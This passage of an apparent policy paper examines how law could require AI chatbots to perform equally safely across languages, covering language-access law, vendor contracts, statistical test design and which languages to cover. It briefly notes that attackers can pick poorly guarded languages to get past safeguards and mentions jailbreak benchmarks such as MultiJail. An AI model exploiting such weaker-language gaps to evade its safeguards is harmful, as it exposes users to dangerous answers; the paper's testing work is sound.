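The hospital could also stop offering the AI system in Hmong and provide interpreters by phone instead. That would probably be lawful, since meaningful access does not require the same tool for everyone. It might be better for many older patients who speak Hmong but do not read it. But if Hmong speakers had to wait until morning for an answer that English speakers could get at midnight, the hospital might have trouble showing that its help was timely.

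The 2024 rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools for clinical decisions that use factors such as race or national origin, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty could cover a chatbot that helps nurses decide whom to see first. But the rule does not list language among these factors, even though the language a patient types in may affect the chatbot's answer more than anything in their medical record.

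### Passing the duty on by contract

These duties do not bind the vendor or the developer just because the hospital uses their product. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal assistance, and selling software to one of them does not normally make a company a recipient. The hospital can still pass on some of the duty through its contract.

For example, it could require the vendor's system to answer at least 90% of the nurses' questions correctly in each language, and require the vendor to repeat the test before changing to a new model. It could also reserve the right to withhold payment or switch off a language if the system fails the test in that language. The vendor would then have a reason to ask the developer for Hmong results, or to choose a different model.

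Public buyers could make such terms common. According to the California Health Care Foundation (2026), California already requires language access in its contracts with the health plans that serve patients in Medi-Cal, its insurance programme for people on low incomes. If the state added a testing requirement, the plans could pass it on to hospitals, and hospitals to vendors. Contract terms can also outlast a change in federal policy. Dynamic Language, a translation company that sells to Washington and Oregon, reports that the language terms in those states' contracts stayed the same while federal guidance changed.

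The hospital may never ask for test results. The law requires it to take reasonable steps but does not list testing among them. A vague contract helps little, because a vendor that promises to "support Hmong" has kept that promise if the chatbot replies in Hmong, even if the reply is wrong.

It is more likely to break between the vendor and the developer. A small vendor usually buys access to a model on standard terms and has little power to change them. Anthropic's advice that customers do their own language tests is fair, but it leaves the testing to companies that cannot retrain the model. If the developer withdraws the old model and the new one is worse in Hmong, the vendor can report the problem or look for another model, but it probably cannot demand a fix.

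Market pressure is also weakest for small languages. Thousands of American hospitals need good Spanish, so a developer that did badly in Spanish would lose a lot of business. Far fewer need Hmong, and a developer could ignore them all and lose little business. Procurement will therefore tend to improve the languages that models already handle well, unless large public buyers insist on good performance in the others.

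There may also be no contract. A patient who goes home and asks ChatGPT in Hmong about the same medicine is outside the hospital's programme, and Section 1557 gives her no claim against OpenAI just for providing the chatbot.

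## Defining equal performance and testing for it

None of these laws states how close a model's results in two languages must be. The drafter of a parity mandate would have to set the largest allowed gap and decide what to measure, how to compare results between languages, which result to use as the reference, and how developers must prove that they comply. Each of these choices can change whether the same model passes or fails.

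### Which quantity should be equal

Parity across languages makes no sense as a goal for dangerous capability, but a rule could require it for the unsafe-response rate, over-refusal or accuracy. A developer often can't equalise all three at once.

Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of its model. The filter gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above a cut-off. It understands Swahili less well than English, so the scores of harmful and harmless Swahili requests overlap more. The developer can move the Swahili cut-off, but only by trading one kind of error for the other:

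| Filter setting | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 2% |
| Swahili, matched to English on harmful requests | 3% | 13% |
| Swahili, matched to English on harmless requests | 19% | 2% |

(The figures assume bell-shaped scores, with harmful and harmless requests four standard deviations apart in English and three in Swahili.)

A parity rule that covered only unsafe responses would push the developer towards the second row, and one that covered only over-refusal would push the developer towards the third. To match English on both, the developer must make the filter better at Swahili or worse at English. A rule should therefore cover both rates, even though that means more testing.

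Face recognition has the same problem. A system can fail to match two photos of one person, or wrongly match photos of two people. In *FRTE Demographics*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes these two error rates separately for each demographic group, because which error matters more depends on the use. For a chatbot, over-refusal probably matters more for questions about medicines, and unsafe responses matter more for questions about explosives.

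Even if both error rates are the same across languages, users may not get equal treatment. Suppose the filter lets through 3% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones in both languages, but one English request in 100 is harmful and only one Swahili request in 1,000. Out of 100,000 requests in each language, the filter blocks 970 harmful and 1,980 harmless ones in English, and 97 harmful and 1,998 harmless ones in Swahili. About 67% of the blocked English requests are harmless, compared with 95% of the Swahili ones. If the company investigates users whose requests it blocks, it will wrongly suspect a larger share of the Swahili speakers it investigates than of the English speakers.

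The danger posed by a given rate of unsafe responses also depends on the model's accuracy in that language. If 3% of answers are unsafe in both English and Swahili, but the unsafe Swahili answers are too muddled to use, the danger is greater in English. If the developer then improves the model's Swahili, the same 3% rate becomes more dangerous.

The drafter must also decide whether to combine different kinds of harm into a single rate. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request in MultiJail generally refuse the others too, which supports combining them. The pattern was much weaker in XSafety and only just met their threshold for treating safety as one trait. A combined rate is a reasonable summary, but it can hide a serious gap in one area, such as self-harm.

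### Difference, ratio, worst language or spread

Health researchers face a similar choice when they compare groups of patients. WHO's *Chapter 20. Pairwise summary measures of health inequality* describes the difference between two groups as an absolute measure of inequality and the ratio as a relative one. They can point in opposite directions:

| Model | English | Swahili | Difference | Ratio | Worst language |
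|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | 3% |
| Model A after an update | 0.2% | 1% | 0.8 points | 5 | 1% |
| Model B | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 | 12% |

The update makes Model A safer in both languages but worsens its ratio. Model B has the best ratio but is by far the least safe. A ratio can thus make a system with almost no errors look worse than one that is less accurate for everyone. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes NIST's efforts to avoid this problem.

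Ratios are also undefined when the English rate is zero, and they change depending on whether the drafter counts failures or successes. Model A's unsafe-response rate is three times as high in Swahili as in English, but its share of safe answers is 97% in Swahili and 99% in English, a ratio of 0.98. The difference is two percentage points for both measures.

The difference also has a weakness, because it depends on how hard the prompts are. If a test contains only requests that nearly every model refuses, all the rates will be close to zero and so will the gaps. A two-point limit therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the test.

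A regulator comparing many languages may want a single figure for all of them. Suppose a model's rate is 1% in 23 languages and 3% in Swahili. One of NIST's measures divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, a kind of average that is less affected by very high values. This gives 2.9, which reflects the large gap between Swahili and the other languages. Another NIST measure takes the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, where zero means perfect equality. This gives only 0.04, because averaging across all 24 languages makes Swahili's large distance count for little.

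If the rate is 3% in 12 of the 24 languages, the average distance rises to 0.24, but the first measure falls to 1.7 even though many more people are worse off. The first measure was NIST's leading candidate in 2022, and an ISO/IEC (2024) standard on differences between groups in biometric systems also includes it. It is good at finding a single neglected language but bad at showing how many languages are neglected.

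Chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst languages in a test. If a model's true rate is 3% in all 24 languages and the developer tests each with 1,140 different prompts, the best and worst results will be about two percentage points apart on average. A rule that limited the observed gap to two points would fail roughly half of such models, even though they perform equally in every language.

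The difference from a stated reference is probably the best choice for a pass mark. It is easy to explain, and its size is the same whether evaluators count safe or unsafe answers.

### Why "no significant difference" is a bad rule

Under one possible requirement, a model would pass if its results showed no statistically significant difference between languages. By convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when the true rates are equal.

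Suppose a model's true rates of unsafe answers are 1% in English and 3% in Swahili. A developer who tests 100 prompts in each language might get one unsafe answer in English and three in Swahili. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large 62% of the time, so the model passes. If the developer tests 1,000 prompts in each language and gets 10 and 30 unsafe answers, that probability falls to about 0.2%, and the model fails. Under this rule, developers are therefore more likely to pass if they test less. Detecting this gap 80% of the time would take about 770 prompts per language, more than twice as many as MultiJail has.

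*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes the general point that a non-significant result can mean either that performance is equal or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) involved more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make an effect statistically significant even if it is far too small to matter. On *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two languages, but it was never more than 4.8 points, well within the 10 points the researchers had decided to tolerate.

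### Putting the burden on the developer

Drug regulators already have a better method. A company that wants to show its new drug is about as good as an old one first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against a reference that still counts as equal performance. It then has to show that the true shortfall is smaller than the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

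For languages, the test could work like this:

1. The regulator sets a margin, such as two percentage points.
2. The developer measures the gap between the Swahili and English unsafe-response rates.
3. It calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap, by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.
4. The model passes only if the whole interval is below two points.

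If the developer tests 100 prompts in each language and gets three unsafe answers in each, the gap is zero but the interval runs from about −4.7 to +4.7 points, so the model fails. With 1,000 prompts in each language, 30 unsafe answers in English and 32 in Swahili, the interval runs from −1.3 to +1.7, and the model passes. The model fails unless the developer provides enough evidence that it is worse in Swahili by less than the two-point margin. A model whose true gap is exactly two points will pass only about 2.5% of the time.

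A non-inferiority test can show that a model is not much less safe in other languages than in English, but it does not prove that the results are equal in both directions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses a two-point margin to compare machine learning methods, makes the same distinction. Some models are least safe in English, and they could pass this test in every other language while giving English speakers much worse protection. The test is enough if the drafter only wants to protect speakers of other languages. Full language parity needs an equivalence test, in which the whole interval must lie between −2 and +2 points.

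Neither test fully protects against careless work, which can make two languages look more alike than they are. Suppose the true unsafe-response rates are 3% in English and 8% in Swahili, but the automated judge misses 70% of unsafe answers in both languages. The measured rates will be 0.9% and 2.4%, so the gap shrinks from five points to 1.5, and with enough prompts the model will pass.

Drug trials have the same problem. FDA regulations have warned since 1985 that two drugs can look similar because both work or because neither does. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) suggests adding a placebo group, where that is ethical, to check that the trial can detect a real difference. A developer could similarly run the test on a version of the model with weakened Swahili safeguards. If the test doesn't detect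 the damage, a pass by the real model is very little evidence of equal performance.

### Choosing the margin

The margin is the largest performance gap between languages that the law allows, so the regulator should set it before anyone sees the results. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages companies from choosing or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard for them to prove that the results didn't influence their choice.

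Some methods don't need a fixed margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin its data support, and *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops the mathematics of margins that depend on the data. These methods could be useful in a published report, but a law with a pass mark still needs a fixed margin. Otherwise, each developer could choose a margin that its own model meets.

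The FDA accepts different margins for different kinds of drugs. For antibiotics, which tend to work far better than no treatment, it commonly accepts a shortfall of 10 to 15 percentage points. For heart drugs, it usually requires the new drug to keep at least half of the old one's benefit. It is stricter when a failure could cause death or other irreversible harm.

A language rule could follow the same logic. If people send a chatbot 10,000 requests about self-harm in Swahili each year, a two-point gap means 200 more harmful answers than at the English rate. An extra 200 answers to requests for rude jokes would be much easier to tolerate. The 10-point margin in *NOLLI* may be fine for puzzles, but it is far too wide for self-harm, since it could let a model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time in English do so more than 12% of the time in Korean.

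Regulators disagree somewhat about what to do when a strict margin would make a study too large. The FDA lets practicality influence the choice of margin. The European Medicines Agency says a company should not pick an arbitrary margin just because it is achievable, and should admit that it cannot prove the claim to the expected standard. The same problem arises for languages such as Javanese, which have few test prompts. A wider margin would make the test easier to pass, but a pass would then represent less protection. It would be more honest to record that nobody has yet shown parity in Javanese.

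### How many prompts a test needs

The approximate number of independent prompts per language is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [E(1 − E) + S(1 − S)] / (M − d)²

- E and S are the true unsafe-response rates in English and Swahili.
- M is the margin.
- d is the true gap, S − E.
- 1.96 keeps the chance of a wrong pass at 2.5% when the true gap equals the margin.
- 0.84 gives the model an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power.

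With true rates of 3% and a two-point margin, the top of the formula is 7.85 × 0.0582 = 0.457. Dividing by 0.02² gives about 1,140 prompts in each language. Small changes to the assumptions have large effects:

| True English rate | True Swahili rate | Margin | Prompts per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 2 points | 1,140 |
| 3% | 3% | 1 point | 4,570 |
| 3% | 4% | 2 points | 5,300 |
| 3% | 2% | 2 points | 420 |
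| 10% | 10% | 2 points | 3,530 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of whether a smaller version of a model performs like the original. It also warns that having enough items makes a test informative but doesn't guarantee that the model will pass.

The third row may matter most in practice. A one-point gap is within the margin, so the model should pass, but the developer needs almost five times as many prompts to show this as it would if there were no gap. Many developers would find it easier to reduce the gap. When the true rates are both 3%, a full equivalence test needs about 1,530 prompts instead of 1,140.

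### Testing many languages at once

The EU has 24 official languages, so a rule that compared each of the others with English would require 23 comparisons. If a regulator tested each difference separately at the usual 5% level, a model that performed equally well in all 24 languages would have a 69% chance (1 − 0.95²³) of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent.

Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each test, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by 23. But a stricter difference test also misses more real problems. With 770 prompts per language, the chance of detecting the gap between 1% in English and 3% in Swahili would fall from 80% to about 40%.

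With non-inferiority tests, an unlucky result hurts the developer. If a model that performs equally well in every language has an 80% chance of passing in each one, its chance of passing in all 23 is 0.8²³, or about 0.6%. Raising that to 80% requires about a 99% chance of passing in each language, which takes about 2,700 prompts per language.

These figures are also calculated as if the comparisons were independent, but the comparisons aren't quite independent because they all use the same English results. If the English sample contains unusually few unsafe answers by chance, every other language will look worse. A developer can reduce this risk by running more tests in English.

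If the model must pass in every language, the regulator doesn't need to make each test stricter, because a model with even one language at or beyond the margin has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing overall. If the regulator instead issues a separate certificate for each language, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be 44% if all 23 languages were exactly at the margin and the tests were independent. A regulator that issues separate certificates should therefore follow the FDA's advice for multiple tests and consider wider confidence intervals.

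The rule would require many more prompts if it also tested each kind of harm separately. Testing Anthropic's 16 policy areas in 23 languages would make 368 comparisons. A model that performs equally well in every language would need about 3,900 prompts per area in each language, or more than 60,000 prompts per language, to have an 80% chance of passing every comparison. A rule could instead set one strict test for the combined rate across all areas and separate tests for a few of the most serious harms.

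### Shared prompts, repeated answers and model updates

Most developers would use the same requests in every language, which usually means they need fewer requests to detect a difference. If a request is hard to handle safely in both English and Swahili, its difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions, and the same math works for one model in two languages.

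If about half of the requests that produce unsafe answers in English also do so in Swahili, the test needs only about 570 requests instead of 1,140. Passing in all 23 languages would take about 1,350 instead of 2,700. These reductions depend on the translations having the same meaning as the English requests.

The same overlap is a disadvantage when a developer combines all the languages into one average. MGSM, a maths exam, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 questions each asked in ten languages. Miller found that the true standard error was 1.88 times what it would have been if all 2,500 were treated as independent. The exam therefore provides about as much information as 700 independent questions.

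Repeated answers to the same request add less information than answers to new requests. If every request had a 3% chance of an unsafe answer, ten answers to one request would be as informative as single answers to ten requests. If 3% of requests always produced unsafe answers and the rest never did, nine of the ten answers would add no information. If the truth were halfway between these cases, collecting ten answers per request would reduce the number of separate requests needed from 1,140 to about 630, and no amount of repetition would reduce it below 570.

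Developers must not count repeated answers as independent prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, warns that this kind of mistake can make standard errors more than three times too small. That figure comes from Miller's analysis of a reading exam with many questions about each passage, so it may not be typical for repeated answers. The same rule applies to reworded requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit, and it cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

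An error of that size could easily change whether a model passes. Suppose the measured gap is 0.5 points and the developer reports a standard error of 0.7. The top of the confidence interval is 1.9, and the model passes. If the true standard error is 1.4, the top is 3.2, and the model should fail.

Repeated testing creates more chances for both kinds of error. If a model performs equally across languages and has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five tests in a year when the developer updates it five times. A model whose performance gap is exactly at the allowed margin would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A rule should therefore require developers to report every attempt and to use new prompts when they retest.

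Developers could use a smaller test for minor updates by comparing the new version with the old one on the same Swahili prompts. If the update changes the results for only 2% of prompts, with as many getting better as getting worse, about 390 prompts should be enough to rule out a two-point decline. But if each of five updates lowered Swahili performance by 1.5 points and still passed, the total decline would be 7.5 points, so the developer would still need to repeat the full test from time to time.

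Monitoring after release could also help. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a non-inferiority test to compare a classifier's estimated accuracy on users' data with its estimated accuracy on test data. The method depends on reliable estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct, which may be hardest to get in the languages where monitoring matters most.

### English or a fixed standard as the reference

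English is a convenient reference because most safety work happens in it, and the standard rises when English improves. But if a model is unsafe in English, other languages have to meet only a low standard. An improvement can also break the rule. Suppose an update lowers the English rate from 3% to 0.5% and the Swahili rate from 3% to 2.8%. The model is safer in both languages, but the gap is now 2.3 points, and the developer would have a reason to hold back the English improvement.

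Zhang and colleagues report that using English as the reference in their statistical model does not drive their main results. The choice of reference matters more in a law because it decides which speakers are entitled to results as good as someone else's. Comparing every pair of the EU's 24 languages would treat them all alike but require 276 comparisons. Using the average of all the covered languages as the reference would be simpler, though the average would change whenever the regulator added a language.

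A fixed standard, such as an unsafe-response rate below 5%, avoids most of these problems. If the true rate is 3%, the developer needs about 810 prompts per language, fewer than the 1,140 for an unpaired comparison with English, because only the tested language's rate has to be estimated. The developer can also judge Swahili without English results.

The disadvantage of a fixed standard is that it depends more on the test. Harder prompts or a stricter judge will raise the rates in every language. Comparing each language with English on the same prompts cancels only part of this effect, because judges may be less reliable in some languages.

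A regulator can use both kinds of reference. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters, devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, does this to address differences in accuracy between skin tones. It recommends an overall error of less than 3%. It also recommends that the average error differ between three skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%. A third test checks for differences using a direct measurement of skin colour. The guidance recommends that manufacturers meet all of these limits with statistical confidence.

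The FDA recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each skin-tone group, so that good results in a large majority don't obscure poor results in a small group. It also recommends at least 3,000 pairs of readings, but bases the sample size mainly on the number of people, because 20 readings from one person aren't independent of each other.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer that updates a device might not need a new clinical study if the change doesn't affect the optics, signal processing or oxygen calculation. Such a clear boundary is harder to find in a language model, because retraining it on English data can also change its answers in Swahili.

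## Choosing which languages are covered

Each additional language requires more testing, so lawmakers have to specify which of the world's 7,000 or so languages a rule covers. They could choose languages based on official status, number of speakers, number of people who use the AI system in that language, severity of risk, or whether the developer claims to support them.

Official status is the easiest rule to apply because the list already exists, but a language may be on the list for political reasons and have few speakers. Counting speakers avoids that problem, although many of those speakers may never use the product. Developers can estimate the number of users from their logs, but people tend to avoid using a chatbot in a language it handles badly. If Santali speakers in India switch to Hindi to get better answers, the logs will show little demand for Santali, and the developer will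 have no duty to improve the chatbot's Santali.

A rule based on risk would focus testing on the languages where mistakes do the most damage, but someone has to judge the risk, and developers may dispute the judgment. A rule based on supported languages suits specialists like Sarvam, which has little reason to test its Indian-language models in Hausa. This rule also lets each developer decide how much testing it must do.

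### Two American thresholds

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires some states and counties to provide ballots and other election materials in a second language as well as English. Under the U.S. Code's *Bilingual election requirements*, a county must do this for a language group if both of these conditions hold:

- More than 5% of the county's voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, belong to the group and have limited English.
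- The group's illiteracy rate is above the national rate. Illiteracy here means not having completed fifth grade.

The 10,000 test is easier to meet than the 5% test in counties with more than 200,000 voting-age citizens, and harder in smaller ones. A county that includes part of an American Indian reservation can also qualify if the group makes up more than 5% of the reservation's Native voting-age citizens. For a whole state, only the 5% test applies, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*.

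The Bureau redoes the calculations every five years, and no court can review them. The 2021 list had 331 counties and smaller areas, plus three states (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Releases 2021 Determinations for Section 203*, 2021). Los Angeles County had to cover the most languages, six, according to NARF, a Native American legal group. A fixed timetable and a final list would spare AI developers a lot of argument, but the list could miss changes in who uses a chatbot during the five years between updates.

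Section 203 covers only Spanish, Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native languages. Michigan Public (2022) explains that Arabic is excluded because the Census Bureau does not class it as an Asian language and federal standards count people of Middle Eastern origin as white. Haitian Creole is excluded because the Bureau classes it as Indo-European. Even a county with 50,000 Arabic-speaking voters with limited English would not have to provide help in Arabic under Section 203. Some states and localities have voluntarily added languages, including Arabic, Haitian Creole, Somali and Polish (Demos, 2024).

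The illiteracy condition also leaves out large groups whose members mostly finished school. There is little reason to copy it in an AI rule, since a well-educated person can still get a dangerous answer about a medicine.

The Justice Department used much lower numbers in its guidance for the police forces, prisons and other bodies it funds. According to the Federal Register (2002), a body had strong evidence that it was meeting its duty on written translation if it translated vital documents for every language group that reached 5% of the people it served or 1,000 people, whichever was less. If a group reached 5% but had fewer than 50 members, a written notice offering free interpreting was enough.

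The threshold would be 500 for a sheriff serving 10,000 people and 1,000, or 0.05% of the population, in a city of two million. The threshold was a "safe harbor", so a body that translated less was not automatically breaking the law. It applied only to written documents, and the duty to provide interpreters had no numerical threshold. The department has since withdrawn this guidance, so its numbers are now only a precedent.

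### Three rules applied to India

India shows how much the choice of rule matters. The Census of India's *Language* (2018) reports the mother tongues people gave in 2011, when the population was about 1.21 billion, and lists 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each. The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution names 22 of them, known as scheduled languages. In the table, the first rule covers those 22, the second covers every language with more than 10 million speakers, and the third uses the 5% figure from Section 203.

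| Rule | Languages admitted | Share of population | Languages dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled languages | 22 | 96.7% | Bhili (10.4 million), Gondi (3.0 million) and 97 others |
| More than 10 million speakers | 14 | 95.3% | Santali (7.4 million), Kashmiri (6.8 million), Nepali, Sindhi, Dogri, Konkani, Manipuri, Bodo and Sanskrit from the schedule, and 98 unscheduled languages |
| More than 5% of the population | 5 | 70.9% | Gujarati (55.5 million), Urdu (50.8 million), Kannada (43.7 million) and 113 others |

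The 5% rule covers Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. The 10-million rule adds Gujarati, Urdu, Kannada, Odia, Malayalam, Punjabi, Assamese, Maithili and Bhili. Section 203's other threshold, 10,000 people, would cover all 121 languages.

A 5% threshold may be reasonable for a county, but in a country as large as India it excludes any language with fewer than about 60 million speakers. A threshold based on a percentage of a chatbot's users would have the same problem. If the chatbot had a billion users, a 0.1% threshold would exclude a language with 900,000 users. An absolute number of users is a safer threshold for very large products.

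The 10-million rule covers eight fewer languages than the schedule but only 1.4 percentage points less of the population. Still, the nine scheduled languages it drops have 28 million speakers between them. A rule based on risk might restore some of them. Kashmiri is an obvious candidate because false rumours can be especially dangerous in a region with a long history of armed conflict.

The schedule also has odd gaps. It omits Gondi but includes Bodo, which has half as many speakers (1.5 million), and Sanskrit, which 24,821 people gave as their mother tongue. It also omits Mizo, the main language of the state of Mizoram.

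None of the three rules covers English. About 129 million Indians speak it, but only 259,678 gave it as their mother tongue. A count of actual users would include it, though developers already test in English. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's main safeguards in seven languages, of which only Hindi is scheduled, so even the 5% rule would require testing in four more Indian languages.

### Dialects, mixed languages and scripts

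These counts depend on what census officials treat as one language. People gave 19,569 different names for their mother tongues. Officials reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues, set aside another 1,474 names as unclassified, and grouped the larger mother tongues into the 121 languages.

Grouping mother tongues into languages changes which ones pass the 10-million rule. According to the *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues*, Hindi's 528 million speakers include 206 million who named a different mother tongue, such as Bhojpuri (50.6 million), Rajasthani (25.8 million), Chhattisgarhi (16.2 million) or Magahi (12.7 million). Bhojpuri alone has about as many speakers as Urdu, but a developer could cover "Hindi" without testing any Bhojpuri. Bhili passes 10 million only as a group, and its largest member, Wagdi, has 3.4 million speakers. If each mother tongue were counted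 separately, 17 would qualify, with the four under Hindi added and Bhili removed.

Regulators could require a developer to run the same requests in standard Hindi and Bhojpuri, and accept a test in one as covering both only if the results are within the non-inferiority margin. They then wouldn't have to decide whether Bhojpuri is a language or a dialect. This would also work for varieties of Spanish. The Justice Department's old guidance warned interpreters that a Cuban and a Mexican may not understand the same word in the same way, which could matter a great deal in a question about a medicine.

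Many people also mix languages. Someone in Delhi might start a sentence in Hindi and finish it in English, but the census records one mother tongue per person, so its speaker counts don't show this mixing. The practical solution is to include mixed requests in the Hindi test, in roughly the proportion that users write them.

Scripts need similar treatment. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and Gondi speakers use at least five scripts. A good result in one script is weak evidence about performance in another. But if a rule required a full test for every combination of language, dialect and script, 14 languages with two dialects and two scripts each would need 56 tests. Most developers would do better to run one larger test per language, with enough requests in each common combination to reveal a serious problem, and to separately test any combination in which the model does badly.

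The Frontier Model Forum agrees that developers should take dialects, mixed languages and scripts into account when choosing what to test for weapons and cyber risks, but it doesn't say how much of each is enough.

### Speech and signing

Written tests don't fully cover a product that people talk to. A voice assistant may mishear a request because of the speaker's accent and give a safe answer to the wrong question. Voice may also be the only useful form for people who cannot read, or whose language has no common written form. Section 203 similarly requires only spoken help where a group's language is unwritten. An AI rule could require tests of every form of input the product accepts in a covered language.

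Sign languages are easy to miss. India's census told its staff to record a deaf person's mother tongue as the language the person's mother usually spoke. No sign language appears among the 121 languages, so every rule based on those numbers leaves out Indian signers. A rule based on official status works better in South Africa, where the official languages include a sign language.

In the United States, disability law protects deaf people more strongly than Title VI protects most speakers of other languages. The Department of Justice says organisations it funds must make communication with disabled people "as effective as communications with others", and may have to provide sign language interpreters. This is close to a parity standard. A text-only interface may not meet that standard, since written English is a second language for many deaf people. A product that accepts video of someone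 signing should have to pass tests in that sign language.

### Broader coverage for deliberate misuse

The Forum proposes three tiers of languages for tests of weapons and cyber risks:

- The top tier would have "full capability", which presumably means the complete set of tests. Developers would choose these languages by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the data and other resources available.
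- The middle tier would have "basic capability" for additional languages.
- The bottom tier would have a minimum level of safety and targeted research for low-resource languages.

The Forum gives no thresholds and names no languages for any tier, so a lawmaker would have to add both. It also argues that tests of whether people can deliberately bypass safeguards should cover more languages than this, because attackers can exploit any language, even one that few people use.

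A regulator can learn almost nothing about the danger from attackers by counting a language's speakers. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail 1% of the time in 49 languages and 30% of the time in a 50th, which has 0.1% of the users. If everyone sends similar requests, the 50th language raises the overall failure rate only from 1% to about 1.03%, and a rule for ordinary users might reasonably leave it out. But an attacker can choose that language and face safeguards that fail 30% of the time.

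No developer can run full tests in hundreds of languages, but it could run a short check in many and a full test in those with poor results. A regulator could also pick languages at random. If it drew 20 out of 100 less-used languages each year, and safeguards were weak in ten of the 100, it would have about a 90% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. If safeguards were weak in only one language, the chance would be 20%, so random draws are better at detecting widespread weaknesses than isolated ones. The regulator should keep the draw secret until testing starts. A permanent public list would let developers prepare for those languages alone and would show attackers which ones nobody checks.

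### The problem with "supported languages"

A rule that covers only the languages a developer says it supports gives the developer a reason to list fewer of them. If the Finnish recruitment company dropped Swedish, Swedish speakers would at least get a human reader. But a chatbot developer can take Hausa off its list while the chatbot goes on answering in Hausa. The developer then saves the cost of testing and keeps its Hausa-speaking users, who probably never see the list.

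Developers would have the strongest reason to drop the languages in which their models do worst. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 2% of the time in eight languages and 12% of the time in two others. If the developer removes those two from its list, the rate is 2% in every covered language, though nothing has changed for any user. Companies might also stop publishing scores for smaller languages if a published score counted as a claim of support.

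A better rule would be based on what the product does. A regulator could send 100 harmless requests in a language and treat the language as available if the chatbot answers most of them usefully. The rule could then cover every available language with more than, say, 100,000 monthly users, whether or not the developer lists it. Because poor service keeps user numbers down, the rule should also cover available languages with many speakers.

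The developer could still avoid the requirement by blocking Hausa, but people who found the chatbot useful despite its faults would lose access to it. For languages below the thresholds, a gentler option is to require a warning, in the user's language, that nobody has tested the chatbot for safety in that language. The warning would take little effort to add and might persuade some people to check an answer about a medicine with a pharmacist. It would not stop an attacker, so the choice of languages for tests of deliberate misuse should not depend on the supported list.

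## Building and grading tests in many languages

The earlier sample size calculations assume that a request means the same thing in every language and that every grade is correct, but neither is guaranteed. Testers write or translate the requests, check them, run the model, grade its answers and then audit a sample of the grades. A mistake at any of these steps can make the performance gap between two languages look larger or smaller than it is.

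### Writing or translating the requests

A harmless example in Malay shows how a translation can go wrong. In the joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, one item asked a model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version translated the instruction but also changed "Hello" to "Helo". *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. Someone who saw only the refusal might think the model was overcautious in Malay.

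Testers can produce items in four main ways:

- **Machine translation** is fast and cheap, but software can easily turn "Hello" into "Helo".
- **Human translation** is slower, but a careful translator would see that "Hello" has to stay in English.
- **Adaptation to local context** changes the details to suit the audience. The Malay item could ask for the Spanish for "selamat pagi" (good morning) instead.
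- **Native authorship** starts from scratch, so a Malay speaker would write a request that people actually make in Malay.

Most test makers combine these methods. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test items), 27 of them about safety. Eight were fully native-authored, two fully translated and two fully AI-generated, and the other 25 were mixtures. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that tested general ability.

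Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features. The safety benchmarks averaged 1.44 for reporting results by language, but only 0.44 for covering dialects and mixed languages. Only five systematically measured over-refusal. These scores are rough. When the second author independently rescored 12 benchmarks, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time. Their agreement on how far a benchmark used native data was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They later made their definitions more precise. A law requiring "native-authored" tests would also have to define the term carefully.

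Translation errors can be very common. According to Mustafa and Wu, the LinguaSafe benchmark found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Having a language model rewrite the translations and people correct them reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Safety tests have an extra problem because the translation software may have its own safeguards. When another benchmark's developers used ChatGPT to translate unsafe content, it refused to translate some of it and altered some of the rest, so they switched translators.

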